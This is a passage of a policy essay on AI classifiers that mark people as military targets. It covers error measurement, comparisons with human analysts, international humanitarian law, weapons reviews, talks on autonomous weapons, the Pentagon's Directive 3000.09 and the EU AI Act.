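An army can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting cases it knows to be wrong among the ones they check. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. If reviewers approved 30 out of 100 planted cases in which a civilian was wrongly marked as a target, commanders would know that the check misses about 30% of errors of that kind. The planted cases would have to resemble the system's real mistakes, so the army would still need to find out what those mistakes are.

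If an attack needs approval, a reviewer who runs out of time delays it, but if the system acts unless someone stops it, the attack goes ahead. This difference matters for American policy because the targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 envisages a move from systems in which people initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

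The passage comes from a chapter about the future, and the doctrine also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Even if that is true, human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, as witnesses told Congress in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

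Bruun and Bo recommend several layers of verification for decision support. When the user of an autonomous weapon can't check its output once it is active, they argue that the user has to exercise control beforehand, by limiting where the weapon operates and what it can target. They consider the risk low when the target is a clearly identifiable military object in an area without civilians. A weapon used this way might still mistake a lorry for a tank, but it wouldn't have to determine anyone's status.

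### People misclassify people too

These systems should in fairness be compared with real human observers, who also make mistakes. Before the August 2021 strike in Kabul, in which Maven played no part, American forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla because intelligence suggested that Islamic State's local branch would use one in an attack. They followed such a car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He was loading water containers, which the observers mistook for explosives. The strike on the car killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

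White Corollas are very common in Kabul. If the city had, for illustration, 5,000 of them and the attackers were using one, the description alone would give each car a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the right one. Once the observers had settled on a car, they took the driver's ordinary errands as further evidence. The air force's inspector general later blamed confirmation bias (the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs), mistakes in carrying out the strike, and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law.

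People can also learn a correlation from the images they see, much as a classifier does. In a 2009 study described in the Lieber Institute's article, American cadets in a rapid shooting exercise responded faster and more accurately to pictures of guns when a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing came first. The study attributed this to stereotypes formed during the long American wars in the region. According to the article, a model trained mostly on pictures of armed Middle Eastern men could make the same association.

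### What would show that machines do better?

Supporters of military AI argue that machines could make fewer such mistakes. Software doesn't get tired, frightened or angry. Developers can also test it on thousands of recorded cases before deployment and then correct a fault in every copy at once, which is faster than retraining every drone crew.

To show that a classifier is better than trained analysts, researchers would have to give both the same cases, with the same information and realistic time limits, and check their answers against an independent source. They would also need to compare false positives at the same rate of missed fighters, since either could avoid false positives by flagging nobody. In the published comparison between Maven and army analysts, the analysts did better, but the comparison is old and concerns objects rather than people.

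Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose analysts wrongly flag 5% of civilians and the software wrongly flags 3%. If the analysts and the software judged separate sets of cases, researchers would need about 1,500 civilian cases in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They should also test the analysts and the software together, because armies say they will use them that way. The combination can do worse than either alone if analysts reject the software's correct answers and accept its wrong ones.

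Two systems with the same average error can also distribute their mistakes differently. When 50 crews each have their own habits, a farmer whom one crew misjudges may be safe with the next. But if all 50 use the same model, and it relies on vests to classify people, every crew will get the same wrong answer about the same people. Those people could be in more danger than before even if the average error fell, so a trial would have to report results for unusual groups separately.

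### What the laws of war require

Several rules of international humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight, apply to classifiers' errors, although the law does not mention classifiers. The principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military targets. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires parties to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

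The protocol doesn't give a probability at which doubt ends, so an output of 81% doesn't settle the legal question, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. A commander who relied on the model would also need some reason to believe it was accurate for people in that place.

The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Wrong labels can also distort this judgement. Suppose eight people are standing near a target and a system labels six of them as fighters, although four of the six are civilians. The commander would weigh the attack as if it endangered two civilians, when it endangers six.

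Under the rule on precautions, attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This rule applies most directly to errors that someone could have caught. If a cheap test with volunteers could have shown that a system relied on vests, the army using it would find it harder to argue that it did everything feasible.

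### Weapons review

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Such a review could catch a shortcut before anyone is in danger, if the lawyers ask for evidence of how the system performs on the population it will classify. But the article doesn't prescribe a method, and states don't have to publish their reviews. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

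This procedure is hard to apply to classifiers. A reviewer can measure how far a shell's fragments fly and expect much the same result in any country, but a classifier's false-positive rate may change with the local clothing. Retraining also changes the system, even if its name stays the same, so the state has to decide which updates require a new review.

It is also unclear whether software that only recommends targets is a weapon, means or method of warfare. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more of the systems that misclassify people under review. But almost any intelligence software contributes to the choice of targets, so a state would still have to decide which software to review.

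Pressure for speed could make reviews less thorough. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September 2026 memo by Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The deadline applies only to these weapons, which are meant to attack drones and so carry a smaller risk of mistaking a civilian for a fighter. Ten days would be very short for reviewing a system that classifies people if the review had to include new tests.

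### Is reducing bias a legal duty?

Bruun and Bo argue that reducing bias may be a legal requirement, because the law already obliges armed forces to take active steps to minimise harm to civilians. They say the duty of constant care arguably means taking account of the whole civilian population, including differences of gender, age, ethnicity and disability. An army that used a person detector without checking whether it detects people in wheelchairs could then be in breach, even if it never meant to harm them.

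The argument is persuasive for errors that an army knows about or could easily find. It is weaker for a shortcut that nobody suspected, because the law requires only feasible precautions. A duty limited to known bias could also discourage armies from looking for more. A duty to test would avoid this, but Bruun and Bo acknowledge that states and experts have yet to work out which specific measures the law requires.

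The Lieber Institute's article goes further and argues that an army should not deploy a targeting system known to have unwanted biases. Taken literally, this could rule out almost every classifier, since Bruun and Bo consider it nearly impossible to eliminate all bias. It could also lead to more deaths if the people who replaced the system made worse mistakes. A more workable rule would compare the system with the best feasible alternative in the place where the system will be used.

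Lawyers also disagree about the ban on adverse distinction, which prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, religion and sex. Bruun and Bo explain that it clearly protects people in a party's power, such as detainees, but that it is less clear whether it also covers targeting. Some commentators believe it does.

If the ban covers targeting, a system that wrongly flags men of one ethnic group more often than others might be unlawful for that reason alone. If it doesn't, a lawyer would have to show that the difference led to a breach of another rule, such as the duty to verify targets. Either way, the ban would not cover errors caused by features such as hillsides or dark vests, unless the people affected belong mostly to one group.

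### Negotiations on autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for a treaty to supplement existing rules. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. One of the ICRC's concerns is that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit. The person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

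A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would most directly remedy their misclassifications, because autonomous weapons would no longer have to distinguish fighters from civilians. The ban would not cover decision-support systems that put names on a list for officers to approve, and it would leave the passengers of wrongly identified vehicles at risk.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Before the Geneva review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report,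 reports that around 100 states favour binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents of this approach.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

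Bruun and Bo found that states increasingly raise bias, usually racial and gender bias, in talks on military AI, but rarely discuss in detail how it causes harm or what to do about it. Naming bias in an international agreement would give reviewers a reason to demand separate test results for different groups. But Blanchard and Bruun showed that the word has no agreed meaning, so states could sign the same sentence and understand it differently. A requirement that tests include people and surroundings like those the weapon will encounter would be more precise, and would also cover errors unrelated to race or gender.

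### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates back to November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), assigns responsibilities for developing and using autonomous functions and sets guidelines to make failures rarer and less harmful, but it does not ban the weapons. Emmons noted on the legal site Lawfare that the 2023 version added a commitment to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities."

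Outsiders can't easily tell what that commitment has achieved. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. By early December there was no public report of a new text, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

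The dispute is partly about testing. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Shorter testing would leave fewer chances to try a system on unfamiliar people and terrain. Others are more concerned about which systems the policy covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

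Congress has taken some steps of its own. The defence act for 2026 has a section that covers notification when the department waives the directive's requirements, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. For 2027, a Senate committee approved more detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senate Democrats then blocked their chamber's bill in July to protest the war with Iran. It had still not advanced when Congress adjourned before the November elections, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

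### Surveillance under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets more specific rules for civilian surveillance. It bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack or finding a missing person. It also bans building face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.

Other systems that identify people at a distance count as high-risk. Their developers will have to train and test them on data that represent the people concerned and the setting, and check the data for bias. The people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities where lawmakers consider this disproportionate.

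These duties address several of the failures in the British police cases, but they do not apply yet, and Britain has left the EU. The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Face-recognition software used by an EU police force would need representative data, but the same software would be exempt if only an army used it.
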